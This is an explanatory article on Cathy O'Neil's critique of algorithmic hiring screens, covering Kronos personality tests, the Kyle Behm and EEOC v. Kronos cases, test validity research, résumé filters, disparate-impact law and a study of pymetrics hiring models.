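# Cathy O'Neil on algorithms in hiring, workplace scheduling and personality tests

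## O'Neil's argument about algorithms and low-wage work

Cathy O'Neil is an American mathematician and data scientist who writes about the harm that automated scoring systems can do to the people they score. Many of her cases come from working life, including personality tests for supermarket applicants, programs that sort résumés, and software that sets baristas' shifts. She took a doctorate in mathematics at Harvard in 1999, held posts at MIT and Barnard College, and then left academia to work as an analyst at the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. The 2008 financial crisis broke a little over a year after she arrived. She told the Harvard Gazette, in *Don't trust that algorithm*, that she came to see the safety ratings on mortgage-backed securities as "a mathematical lie" because they implied statistical evidence that nobody had. She moved to a firm that modelled financial risk and built a better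 model there, but found that nobody wanted it. In 2011 she joined Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement against the power of the banks, and she went on to run a working group on finance at Columbia University for years. By then she had left finance for data science in advertising technology, where she thought she saw the same habits she had just left behind. Her book about those habits came out in 2016.

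### Models, proxies and objectives

In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, O'Neil (2016) uses "model" to mean any simplified picture of a process that is used to predict what will happen. Her usual example is cooking for her family. The inputs are the food in the kitchen, the time she has and what she knows of her children's tastes, and the output is dinner. In 99% Invisible's *The Age of the Algorithm*, she explained that she counts dinner a success if her children eat vegetables, whereas her eight-year-old would have asked whether there was Nutella. She also leaves instant noodles off the list of ingredients. The cook therefore chooses the data and the objective before any calculation starts, and another cook could make different dinners in the same kitchen.

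Employers cannot observe in advance how well an applicant will work, so they usually rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins such as questionnaire answers, credit scores or postcodes. O'Neil contrasts this with baseball, where statisticians use direct records of play, such as balls, strikes and hits, and can check their predictions against a dozen or so new games a day.

The objective matters as much as the proxy. A company might want the most capable staff, the staff least likely to quit, or just fewer applications to read, and the same data will yield a different filter for each. It must also decide how much each kind of mistake matters. In *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms*, O'Neil gives the example of a child-abuse hotline, whose staff must decide how many needless investigations they would accept to avoid missing one real case. In hiring, the two mistakes are taking on someone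 who turns out badly and rejecting an applicant who would have done the job well (a false negative). A company that worries only about bad hires will accept many false negatives.

Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a think tank, published a reply to O'Neil's essay in which he objected to her claim that no algorithm is morally neutral. He pointed out that a program that plays checkers hides no moral dilemma, and that the moral weight comes from how an algorithm is used. That seems right about checkers, but it does little to weaken her argument here, since a hiring screen always has a use and always affects people. Watney's other objection is stronger. He noted that every concrete harm in her essay came from a public body, and argued that competition and concern for their reputations keep private companies careful. The cases from low-wage work count against this objection, because supermarkets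 and coffee chains are private companies with plenty of competitors.

O'Neil calls the models she fears "weapons of math destruction" and uses three tests to identify them. The first is opacity, or whether the model's workings, or even its existence, are hidden from the people it scores. The second is scale, or whether the model reaches, or could grow to reach, very large numbers of people. The third is damage, or whether it works against the interests of the people it scores. O'Neil admits that she applies the tests loosely, including some models that are still small and some that help some people while many others suffer. She does not apply the label to Gild, a start-up that searched the internet for talented programmers, because its scores mostly rewarded people and the company was too small to set a standard for its industry.

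Many of the models O'Neil condemns also create a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions help produce the conditions that seem to justify them. In an invented example, a chain of shops buys a screening program that marks down anyone who has been out of work for more than six months, assuming they are unreliable. A cashier whose shop closed seven months ago applies and is rejected. Three months later, still out of work partly because of that rejection, she applies to a second chain that uses the same program and gets an even lower score. Anyone who looks at the figures will see that people with long gaps tend to stay unemployed, and may take this as proof that the program works. O'Neil describes a similar loop with credit scores. Employers who reject applicants with bad credit leave them without the wages to pay their bills, and their credit gets worse.

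O'Neil tends to treat two separate problems in the cashier's case as one. The rejection has damaged her record. The chain that rejected her also doesn't know how she would have worked, so its files cannot contain evidence that the program was mistaken. That gap in its files would remain even if she had found an excellent job the next morning.

### Why low-wage workers fare worst

Better-paid workers face these problems too, but O'Neil thinks low-wage workers suffer most from them. Her reasons are mostly economic, and they build on one another.

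O'Neil argues that the privileged are "processed more by people, the masses by machines" because assessing people individually costs more. An expensive law firm relies on recommendations and interviews. A fast-food chain has far more applicants and far less to spend on each, so it buys cheap software that can screen them in bulk.

O'Neil argues that employers have less reason to learn from hiring mistakes when the jobs are low-paid. She imagines that the Los Angeles Lakers pass over a college point guard because his record shows few assists, and a season later he is Rookie of the Year for the Utah Jazz and leads the league in assists. The Lakers' analysts would go back to their model to find out what they missed, because one player may be worth millions of dollars. She then imagines that an applicant rejected by the supermarket chain Kroger goes to McDonald's and is running the whole franchise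 within about a year. On whether anyone at Kroger would reexamine the test, she writes, "Not a chance, I'd say." She says basketball teams manage individuals, while companies that hire at the minimum wage are "managing herds" and have little reason to adjust their hiring filters unless something goes badly wrong with the workforce.

Both stories are made up. O'Neil offers no survey of how often employers re-examine their tests, and she infers from their incentives that they hardly ever do. Her book shows that the same employers do study one kind of mistake quite closely. They build models to predict who will quit, because replacing a worker on $50,000 a year costs about $10,000, according to an estimate she takes from the Center for American Progress. Companies can see what they lose when a worker quits, but they have no record of what they lose when a good applicant never gets an interview.

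The best reply to O'Neil comes from Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He granted that one wrongly rejected applicant may not be worth a company's attention, but argued that over time, especially at a large company, any systematic error will cost enough that ordinary greed leads somebody to fix it. This holds only if the company can see the loss and a competitor can profit by hiring the people it rejected. The loss is hard to see when the company keeps no data on those people, and a competitor will find it hard to profit from them if it has bought the same test. O'Neil told 99% Invisible that vendors sell one personality test to every business that will pay for it, without designing it for the particular job. Sanchez's argument looks much stronger where employers use different screens or try hiring some of the people who fail.

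The third step in O'Neil's argument is that more people want low-paid work than there are jobs, and few of them have an effective union. This further reduces what employers lose by making mistakes, since a chain that rejects a good cashier loses only the difference between her and the next applicant. It also weakens people who already have jobs. They stay in posts that pay barely eight dollars an hour and put up with erratic shifts (Starbucks is her main example) because they expect the next employer to use the same kind of software. O'Neil was writing in the years after the 2008 recession, and this part of her argument depends more on the balance of power between workers and employers than on mathematics. It should therefore be weaker whenever employers have to compete for staff.

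Lastly, hardly anyone can object. Applicants for minimum-wage jobs usually hear nothing back, so they do not know that a test eliminated them, and those who find out can seldom afford a lawyer. Kyle Behm, the student whose rejection by Kroger is O'Neil's central hiring case, had a friend at the store who told him about the test and a father who was an attorney. O'Neil thinks there would probably have been no legal challenge without both of them.

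O'Neil's argument does not require companies to be malicious. She says a business that turned down potential savings would be acting against its nature, so she looks to regulators, unions, legislators and the press to apply opposing pressure.

### Secrecy, choice and proof

O'Neil still makes the same argument ten years after *Weapons of Math Destruction*, though her list of examples has changed. In a July 2026 episode of the Super Data Science Podcast, *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O'Neil* (2026), the host asked her whether large language models called for a sequel. She answered that an algorithm is frightening because it is secret, nobody is responsible for checking its results or answering for its mistakes, and people cannot opt out. Technical sophistication, she said, had never been the reason: "They could be flow charts." Some of the systems that alarm her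 most, the ones judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, can be questionnaires with the points added up.

Secrecy is the same test as the old one of opacity. Having no way out overlaps with scale but suits jobs better, because a screening test at the only large employer in a small town might reach few people and still leave them nowhere else to go. Unaccountability has replaced damage on the list. Under these criteria, a points-based personality test from the early 2000s can be as dangerous in low-wage hiring as anything built on current AI.

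In the same interview, with the Super Data Science Podcast, she explained why people hurt by these systems so rarely win. Most algorithmic harm, she said, is statistical. A hiring system may be biased against women, yet any one woman might have lost the job for a good reason. In an invented example, 100 men and 100 equally able women take a test, and 60 of the men pass but only 40 of the women. At the men's rate, 40 women would have failed anyway, but 60 did, so 20 women failed because of the bias, and nobody can say which 20. Each of the 60 can show only a one-in-three chance that she is one of them, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard that civil claims usually require. The comparison between the groups is still strong evidence about the test, and with enough applicants it becomes very hard to explain away. A court could then estimate what the women lost as a class.

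All of this requires records that the employer and the vendor hold. Through her auditing firm and a nonprofit, O'Neil now tells lawyers which data to demand. She told 99% Invisible that the simplest thing to measure is "for whom this fails".

In his reply to O'Neil, Sanchez drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same facts. He wrote that bias is notoriously hard to remedy when thousands of managers each make slightly prejudiced decisions, whereas a single program gives critics one target that somebody can test and adjust. He has a point, and O'Neil's own auditing work relies on it. But a program is easier to test than a manager only for people who have access to its results, which rejected applicants don't.

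### Kronos

Kronos (now UKG), the company behind the test that Behm took, started out making time clocks. According to Halasz, in *Kronos, Inc*, an MIT graduate named Mark Ain founded it in 1977 with an inventor, Larry Baxter, after the pair had considered 150 possible products. Their electronic time clock went on sale in December 1979 for a little under $1,000, when mechanical ones cost about $400. It added up each worker's hours, which clerks had previously done by hand. Development took nearly three years instead of the planned six months, mainly because the software had to handle hundreds of different company rules on matters such as overtime and how late a worker could arrive before losing pay.

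Controlling labour costs soon became the selling point. By 1985 managers could program the clocks to stop people from punching in early and earning unauthorised overtime. Marriott was putting $4 million worth of the equipment into 150 hotels and expected to save at least $6.5 million a year, mostly on labour. Ten years later, Halasz reports, Kronos was selling shops and hotels a system that calculated how many staff they needed for the expected business and combined that with information about each employee to produce a complete work schedule. Managers could then compare their labour spending with their budget.

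Kronos moved into hiring tests by buying Unicru, an Oregon company whose software assessed applicants for hourly jobs at large employers including Best Buy, Toys "R" Us and Marriott. It announced the $150 million deal in August 2006. Frauenheim (2006), in *Kronos Expands Offerings Following Unicru Acquisition*, reported Kronos's explanation that customers would be able to connect how they selected employees with how those employees performed. This would provide half of the feedback O'Neil finds missing, because an employer would see which recruits had disappointed but learn nothing about the applicants the test had rejected. Kronos later bought a second recruiting company, Deploy Solutions. By then, according to Forrester's *Kronos Buys Deploy Solutions*, it was selling Unicru's assessment as Kronos Workforce Acquisition, and its customers included Home Depot, Best Buy and IKEA.

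## Kyle Behm and the personality test for supermarket jobs

In 2012 Kyle Behm, a student in his early twenties, applied for an hourly job at his local Kroger supermarket. He had done similar work before, and a friend at the store had told him about the opening and recommended him. Kroger turned him down. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Are workplace personality tests fair?*, an employee told him that he had scored "red" on the personality test in the online application, and that this meant he might ignore customers when he felt upset or angry. About 18 months earlier, doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder. He had not told Kroger, and the law did not require him to.

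Behm also applied for hourly jobs at Finish Line, Home Depot, Lowe's, PetSmart, Walgreens and the restaurant company Yum Brands, and all six rejected him. His father, Roland, a retired Nokia lawyer, contacted these companies and Kroger. In O'Neil's account, he and Kyle gave notice of a class action, which was still pending when she finished her book. The Wall Street Journal had already given a different account in 2014. It reported that most of the companies denied wrongdoing but suggested they could find Kyle a suitable job if he agreed not to take legal action. Father and son instead filed discrimination charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination laws, hoping to change how the companies hired. The EEOC added the complaints against Kroger and PetSmart to an investigation it had begun in 2007 and reviewed the other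 five separately.

The EEOC took no public action on the charges, according to *Essential Work*, a study of large hourly employers by Rieke, Janardan and colleagues (2021) for the nonprofit Upturn. The agency keeps its settlement talks confidential, so there might be no public record if one of the companies settled. Kroger did drop many of the questions that had troubled the Behms and cut its test from 17 pages to 11, but it would not discuss why.

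### From answers to a colour

A 2012 version of Kroger's test had about 80 personality statements, including "You are always cheerful" and "You have no big worries". Applicants rated each on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Software combined the answers into a score, which determined the applicant's colour. Vendors let each employer adjust the scoring, but David Scarborough, the chief scientist at Kronos, gave one cut-off in which red meant the lowest quarter of scores and managers were "strongly discouraged" from hiring anyone in it. *A Brave New, Though Likely Illegal, World* (2013), a blog that campaigned against such tests, is the source of the quotation. It also reports that the software used a neural network, a program that adjusts its own calculations to fit examples, to learn how an employer's best workers tended to answer. If so, applicants scored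 well by answering as those workers did.

Most people can guess what an employer wants to hear about cheerfulness, so some vendors make applicants choose between two unattractive or two attractive descriptions. O'Neil quotes a McDonald's question that made applicants choose between finding it hard to stay cheerful when problems pile up and "Sometimes, I need a push to get started on my work." Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, an industrial psychologist, linked the first answer to neuroticism and conscientiousness and the second to low ambition. Kroger asked applicants whether "unique" or "orderly" described them better at work. Chamorro-Premuzic associated "unique" with openness and narcissism, and "orderly" with conscientiousness and self-control. O'Neil points out that kindergarten teachers tell children they are unique, and that the same children may be turned down for a minimum-wage job years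 later for describing themselves that way.

Her examples show how forced choices work, but they probably don't explain Behm's result, since the 2012 test used agree-or-disagree statements. No public evidence shows that his illness caused his red score, though that is a reasonable inference. Someone with bipolar disorder who answers honestly may well disagree that he is always cheerful, and Behm said he thought it would be unethical to lie. But plenty of people without a diagnosis would disagree too. Because his answers and the weight the software gave them are secret, outsiders can't tell what he would have scored without the illness.

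### Medical examinations and screening out

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 forbids employers to give medical examinations before making a job offer, even if the examinations are accurate. EEOC guidance lists seven factors that can make a test medical, and one may be enough. The factors include whether the test's designers meant it to reveal an impairment and whether a health professional interprets the results.

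The leading case on personality tests is Karraker v. Rent-A-Center, which a federal appeals court in Chicago decided in 2005. Rent-A-Center required employees seeking promotion to answer 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that clinicians use in diagnosing mental illness. The company argued that it scored the answers for traits relevant to work and made no diagnoses. The court held that the test was a medical examination because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness, and using it would probably hurt the promotion chances of people with a mental illness.

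Opponents of the Kronos test argued that the same rule covered it. *A Brave New, Though Likely Illegal, World* argued that the test was based on the Five Factor Model, which describes personality by extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. It claimed that testing these traits can reveal mental disorders, and that because psychologists had written the scoring rules, a health professional was in effect interpreting every result. Neither point is as strong as the argument in Karraker. Psychologists developed the five factors to describe ordinary differences between people, and a trait can be more common among people with a disorder without the test having been designed to detect it. The EEOC did find that Target had broken the rule, but psychologists interpreted Target's assessment, whereas software produced the result at Kroger. Zillman (2015) reported that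 Target dropped its challenged assessments before the matter reached court.

O'Neil expected Behm's dispute to depend on whether the test was medical. Another ADA rule suits his complaint better. It bars employers from using a test that screens out disabled people, or tends to, unless they show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An applicant relying on this rule does not have to prove that the test is medical or that anyone meant to discriminate.

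It is hard to prove that a test discriminates against disabled people. Federal guidelines on race and sex rely on comparing the pass rates of different groups, the sort of statistical proof O'Neil favours. The EEOC explains that those guidelines do not cover disability because disabilities vary too much and there is often little data about any one of them. A test might reject many people with depression and hardly affect people who are deaf, so comparing all disabled applicants with everyone else could miss the problem.

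Regulators can still examine the questions, as they did in Rhode Island, where the drugstore chain CVS had asked applicants whether they agreed that "There's no use having close friends; they always let you down." The regulators found probable cause to believe that CVS might have broken a state law against asking applicants about their health. CVS removed the questions and settled without admitting wrongdoing. O'Neil goes further than the regulators did, writing that they found CVS was illegally screening out people with mental illnesses.

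### Vicky Sandy and *EEOC v. Kronos*

The investigation that absorbed Behm's complaint against Kroger began with Vicky Sandy, who has hearing and speech impairments. In May 2007 she applied to be a cashier, bagger and stocker at a Kroger in Clarksburg, West Virginia. She said a manager told her she would not be a good fit because of the way she spoke. The appeal ruling, *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Kronos Incorporated* (Chagares, 2010), says the test played a part in the hiring decision. Sandy scored 40% on 50 statements that Kronos used to measure traits such as patience and attentive listening. The report Kroger received rated her as less likely to "listen carefully, understand and remember" and advised the interviewer to listen for clear enunciation.

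In Sandy's case, that advice came close to an instruction to mark her down for her impairments. The manager interviewed her, and Kroger said he found some of her answers unintelligible, so he might have rejected her without the test. But Kroger acknowledged relying on the score at least in part, and the EEOC asked for the evidence behind it.

Kroger did not supply the validity studies, which compare test scores with performance at work, so the EEOC subpoenaed Kronos. A district judge called the request "breathtaking" and limited it to three kinds of job in West Virginia over 17 months, and to studies that Kronos had done solely for Kroger. The appeals court removed those limits in 2010, noting that Kroger used the test across the country. But the court refused to let the EEOC collect evidence about race, because Sandy, who is white, had complained only about disability.

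The district judge then widened the order but still restricted the validity studies Kronos had to produce. In September 2012 the appeals court overruled him again. According to FindLaw's summary of the ruling in *Equal Emp't Opportunity Comm'n v. Kronos Inc* (2012), studies did not have to relate to Kroger to be relevant. This helped anyone questioning a standard test, because a vendor may have done its only serious research for a different customer. Two months later the court amended its opinion at the EEOC's request. Under the amended wording, in the Third Circuit's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Kronos Incorporated* (2012), the agency must investigate whether a test screens out disabled applicants and can also investigate whether it is unrelated to the job or unnecessary to the business.

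Employers had a serious argument for secrecy. The court was told that publishing a properly validated test would destroy both its validity and its commercial value, and applicants with the scoring key could certainly fake their answers. But a regulator can read a test without publishing it, and the court sent the terms of confidentiality back to the district judge for closer review. These rulings all concerned documents, and none decided whether the test discriminated. The EEOC was still investigating in 2014, seven years after Sandy complained.

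### How well personality tests predict performance

An employer that has to show a test is job-related will usually point to its predictive validity, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance. Zero means the scores don't predict performance at all, and one means they predict it perfectly. Citing Frank Schmidt of the University of Iowa, who combined a century of research, O'Neil says personality tests are only a third as predictive as cognitive tests and fall far below reference checks. Schmidt's figures were about 0.65 for cognitive tests, 0.26 for reference checks and 0.22 for conscientiousness, usually the most useful of the five personality traits. O'Neil is right about the comparison with cognitive tests, but "far below" exaggerates the gap with reference checks.

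Paul Sackett and three colleagues revised such estimates in 2022. Researchers can normally measure performance only among people whom a company has hired, and those people's scores tend to be bunched together, which makes the correlation look smaller than it is. Sackett's group argued that earlier studies had often corrected far too much for this. The group's own estimates were 0.31 for cognitive tests and 0.19 for conscientiousness. Personality tests therefore look about as predictive as before, but the cognitive tests O'Neil compared them with look much less so. The estimate for unstructured interviews, the traditional alternative, was also 0.19. Questions about behaviour at work predicted performance somewhat better than general ones, at about 0.25 for conscientiousness, so Kroger's later "When at work I…" questions may be an improvement.

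A test whose scores have a correlation of 0.2 with job performance makes many mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the better half would be suitable for the job, and the employer rejects the half with the lower scores. If scores and performance follow the usual bell curves, the proportion of applicants in the upper half on both is 1/4 + arcsin(0.2)/2π, or about 0.282. About 282 suitable people would therefore pass and 218 would be rejected, whereas tossing a coin would pass about 250 suitable people. A test with a validity of 0.31 would still reject about 200 suitable people. If the employer rejected only the lowest quarter, the red group in Scarborough's description, about 100 of the 250 people rejected would be suitable.

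The employer still gains something, because about 56% of those who pass are suitable, compared with 50% of all applicants. A chain that hires thousands of people can profit from that difference if the test is cheap. But a score is very weak evidence about any one applicant, and this is O'Neil's best point against using it to deny someone an interview.

Industrial psychologists disagree about how useful these correlations are. Deniz Ones of the University of Minnesota told The Wall Street Journal that the tests have some predictive value and that employers can learn about a person's work ethic from conscientiousness scores. Fred Morgeson of Michigan State University said the link with performance was "much lower than the field has led us to believe." Rieke and colleagues cite a review of integrity tests, which are meant to measure honesty. In that review, studies by the tests' publishers found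 nearly twice the validity that independent studies did.

The 2021 documentary *Persona* told Behm's story alongside the history of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types. Industrial psychologists commonly reply to such criticism that hiring tests shouldn't be judged by Myers-Briggs. Its publisher warns against using it to select staff, whereas tests built for selection usually score people on continuous scales that researchers can compare with job performance. That is a fair objection to treating all personality tests alike, but it would help Kronos more if outsiders could see those comparisons for its own test.

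### Evidence from a retail chain

The best evidence for such a test is *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2008), by the economist David Autor and the same David Scarborough. They studied a national retail chain whose 1,363 stores switched within about a year from informal hiring to a computerised personality test. Because the stores switched at different times, they could compare tested and untested recruits at the same store while allowing for changes over time. Scarborough had helped build the test they evaluated, which came from Unicru, the company Kronos later bought.

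Median tenure rose by 10% or more among recruits who had taken the test. Minority applicants scored lower on average, yet the chain hired about as many of them as before. Autor and Scarborough argued that store managers' informal judgments had already reflected similar average differences, so the test mainly helped the chain choose better within each group.

The EEOC reached a less favourable conclusion about other retailers. EEOC (2018) announced an agreement with Best Buy after finding that personality tests the company used between 2003 and 2010 had probably put applicants at a disadvantage because of race or national origin. The agency reached a similar agreement with CVS. These findings can be consistent with those of Autor and Scarborough, who asked whether minority hiring fell when the test replaced managers' judgment. Adverse-impact investigators instead check whether some groups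 pass the test at a markedly lower rate, which can happen even if the test does no worse than biased or ill-informed managers.

O'Neil's mathbabe post *Workplace Personality Tests* (2015) offered another explanation for a 25% fall in staff turnover since 2000, which vendors were crediting to their tests. She thought workers had lost the bargaining power to leave bad jobs, partly because of the recession. That cannot explain the difference Autor and Scarborough found, since their tested and untested recruits faced the same labour market, years before the recession. It may still explain much of the national fall, but a study of one chain cannot show whether it does.

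The study did not examine disability, so it provides no evidence on Behm's complaint. A chain could reject nearly everyone with bipolar disorder and still show the same results, with recruits staying longer and as many minority workers hired as before.

### Tests and the law since Behm's case

O'Neil reports an estimate that 60 to 70% of prospective American workers faced tests like Behm's. The original estimate in The Wall Street Journal also covered tests of skills and cognitive ability, so it overstates how many faced personality tests. Rieke and colleagues applied for entry-level jobs at 15 large employers between early 2020 and March 2021 and found that five used personality tests: Amazon, CVS, Home Depot, Walgreens and Walmart. Kroger gave the researchers no test and invited them to an in-person meeting.

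Some of the questions had little obvious connection with the work. Home Depot asked whether applicants saw themselves as "sophisticated in art, music, or literature." CVS made them choose between "It is important to question authority" and always doing what a manager says, a question the researchers thought might help a company avoid hiring union supporters. Walmart was the only employer to reveal a test result, and it did not say which test the applicant had failed. With one application per company and no view of the scoring, the researchers could not determine which applicants the answers eliminated.

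The ADA's rule against screening out disabled people remains in force, but the federal government now does less to explain and enforce rules of this kind. In 2022 the EEOC published guidance that used a case much like Behm's, in which an applicant with major depression answers a personality test's questions about optimism negatively and loses the job. The agency warned that this could be unlawful if the applicant was able to do the work. It took the guidance off its website in January 2025, and that April President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on a policy's unequal effects. The American Civil Liberties Union had alleged in a 2024 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission that Aon, a large testing vendor, marketed a personality test as free of bias although it was likely to screen out autistic people and people with mental health conditions.

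Home Depot, one of the companies that rejected Behm, now explains its hiring steps in plain language and lets applicants ask for a waiver of the online assessment, according to The Arc, a charity for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. But an applicant will only ask for a waiver if she already suspects that the assessment will count against her. When Rieke and colleagues applied for their 15 jobs, three employers mentioned accommodations just before a test, and none of them explained what the test would involve.

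## Automated hiring screens and the attempt to audit them

The Kronos test asked applicants to describe themselves, but many other screens work from records. O'Neil's earliest example of one is from St George's Hospital Medical School in south London. The school had about 2,000 applications for 150 places, and staff had to cut them to 500 before the interviews. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to make this first cut, which the school hoped would save work and reduce differences between screeners. According to the AI Incident Database's *Racist AI behaviour is not a new problem*, Franglen based the program on past admissions data. Its choices came to match the admissions panel's 90 to 95% of the time, and the school relied on it from 1982 to 1986.

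The panel had been turning away women and people with foreign names, so the program did the same. O'Neil explains that staff had rejected many applications written in poor English. The program couldn't judge anyone's English, but it could link past rejections to birthplaces and surnames. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that a non-European name could put an applicant at a 15-point disadvantage. The school had judged the program by how often it agreed with the panel. That check could never have exposed the problem, because a program that copied the panel's prejudices would agree with the panel more often than a fairer one.

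Two senior lecturers, Dr A. Burke and Dr J. Collier, reported the program in December 1986. According to a *British Medical Journal* editorial, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. That is at most 4% of the 1,500 or so rejections. No rejected applicant could have spotted the pattern from one letter. The commission found the school guilty of discrimination but chose not to serve a formal notice on it. In *A racist episode*, Collier (2020) recalled that most of his colleagues ostracised him and that he heard he had lost any chance of a professorship.

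O'Neil proposes a digital version of the blind audition, in which orchestras hear musicians play behind a screen. She says the school should have removed applicants' names, gender, race and geography and kept only the information that mattered for studying medicine.

Xerox did something like this with a model that predicted which call-centre applicants would soon quit. Applicants who lived far from the job were more likely to leave, but managers noticed that many of them came from poor neighbourhoods, so Xerox took distance out of the model. O'Neil credits the company with accepting slightly worse predictions for the sake of fairness. Better statistics would not have removed the correlation, because it was real, so somebody had to look at who was losing out and decide that the extra accuracy didn't justify it.

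### Résumé filters and the 72 percent

Large employers usually process résumés with an applicant tracking system, software that extracts skills and experience from each one and stores them in a database. Some systems also score each résumé against the job description and rank the applicants. Abdel-Halim (2012), in *12 Ways to Optimize Your Resume for Applicant Tracking Systems*, advised applicants to use the job advertisement's wording and to avoid images, arrows and fancy fonts, which the software could not read. O'Neil objects that such tricks favour people with the money and knowledge to use them. She concedes that good paper and a good typewriter once gave the same people a similar advantage.

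O'Neil also writes that 72 percent of résumés are never seen by human eyes. Her notes cite an article by Abdel-Halim, which gives no source for the number. Abdel-Halim co-founded Resunate, which sold a tool for tailoring résumés to these systems, so she had a commercial interest in a high figure. According to Fortune's *How to keep your resume from getting lost in cyberspace* (2014), a similar claim of 75 percent probably came from Preptel, a firm that also sold services to job seekers.

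Enhancv, another résumé company, has since published a study calling the idea a myth. BetaNews' *Study debunks viral claim that AI filters out most job applicants* reported that 92% of the 25 American recruiters and personnel staff interviewed said their systems did not automatically reject résumés for formatting or content. HR Gazette's *Resume Screening* added that 36% used the software's match scores only as a guide and always checked them by hand. Interviews with 25 people about their own habits can't settle the matter either. The interviewees also said that many applicants failed to reach an interview because of the number of applications and the timing of submissions, which is compatible with many résumés going unread.

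The recruitment site ERE describes two ways this happens. An applicant may give a disqualifying answer to a "knock-out" question, or a recruiter may see a low score and reject the application without opening it. In the second case, the software's score in effect determines the recruiter's decision. O'Neil's percentage has no reliable support, although the practice she describes does exist.

### Are human recruiters any better?

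O'Neil herself cites some of the strongest evidence against leaving hiring to people. In 2001 and 2002, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented résumés. Applicants with white-sounding names such as Emily Walsh got 50% more callbacks than similarly qualified applicants with names such as Lakisha Washington. A stronger résumé helped applicants with white-sounding names considerably but made little difference for the others.

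Managers can also do harm by overruling a test. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Recruits stayed about 15% longer once the test was in use. Managers could still choose a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one, but the more often they did so, the sooner their recruits tended to leave. If they had mostly been spotting talent that the test missed, their exceptions should have produced better recruits. Length of stay is only one measure of a good employee, but the result casts doubt on the idea that managers' discretion would help applicants like Behm.

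In 2026, a Super Data Science Podcast listener who evaluates AI models at Deutsche Bank asked O'Neil whether people hold AI to a higher standard than humans. O'Neil replied that she was "all for doing both". She said an organisation should run its human and automated processes in parallel before switching, and at the very least keep comparing them afterwards. To do that, it must first decide what counts as a good decision. She thinks some organisations buy software to avoid arguing about that. Her example was the school officials who could not agree on how to evaluate teachers and then adopted a scoring model without comparing it with the old methods.

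Her proposal would have caught many problems, but St George's would have passed if the school had compared only the two lists of names. An employer also needs to see how each process treats different groups. To learn which process chooses better workers, the employer would have to hire some people whom one process had rejected.

### *Griggs* and adverse impact

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971) was narrower than O'Neil's account, which says the Court found intelligence tests for hiring "discriminatory and therefore illegal". Duke Power had confined Black workers at a North Carolina power station to its lowest-paid department. When the Civil Rights Act took effect, the company began to require satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests, one of them a general intelligence test, for entry to better jobs. The tests excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate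 than white applicants, and the company had no evidence that they predicted job performance. The Court held that an employer may not use such a test unless it is related to the job, even if nobody intends to discriminate. It expressly allowed tests that meet this condition.

The ruling was not a ban, and the same rule covers personality tests, résumé filters and anything else an employer uses to select people. This contradicts O'Neil's later account, in which the industry escaped the ruling by switching to personality tests.

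Regulators check for adverse impact with a "four-fifths" rule of thumb. They divide a group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants pass, the ratio is 0.75, which is below 0.8 and may justify an investigation if chance is an unlikely explanation.

### One vendor, many employers

O'Neil's case against automated screens depends heavily on scale. She argues that human employers had biases too, but these varied from one company to the next, so somebody like Behm might still have found a job. When every company buys the same test, an applicant who is screened out by one is screened out by all of them.

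The arithmetic supports her in the extreme case. If ten employers each pass half of their applicants and decide independently, the chance of failing at all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. If all ten use one shared score with the same cut-off, the chance is 1 in 2, because every employer gets the same result. The average applicant passes five screens in both cases, but with the shared score half of the applicants pass all ten and the rest fail all ten.

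Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured where some of them fall, using records of about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by a single vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, planning and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who played like the employees. The researchers believe employers usually rejected the rest, since a position attracted 2,404 applications on average.

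Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But American rules apply to each job separately, and overall rates can hide disparities within jobs. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its overall rates for men and women might still be equal.

Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions with enough data, after correcting for the number of comparisons. These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Adverse impact against Asian applicants appeared in 5.3% of positions, which received about 15% of all applications from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended every group at those positions at the rate of the most successful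 group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed the screen.

These findings weaken O'Neil's case for blind auditions. The games didn't explicitly include race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model, yet the disparities remained. The findings don't prove illegal discrimination, because the researchers couldn't tell whether the models were job-related or whether a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the number of affected applications is probably higher than reported.

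The researchers then looked at people who applied more than once. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If the decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, only about 3% of people would be rejected from all four positions and 0.02% from all ten. In their own comparison, the researchers used each position's actual rejection rate and also found far more people rejected everywhere than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

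Employers occasionally used identical models, but this explains little of the result because very few people applied to two employers with the same model. A more important reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so different models scored the same performance, often similarly.

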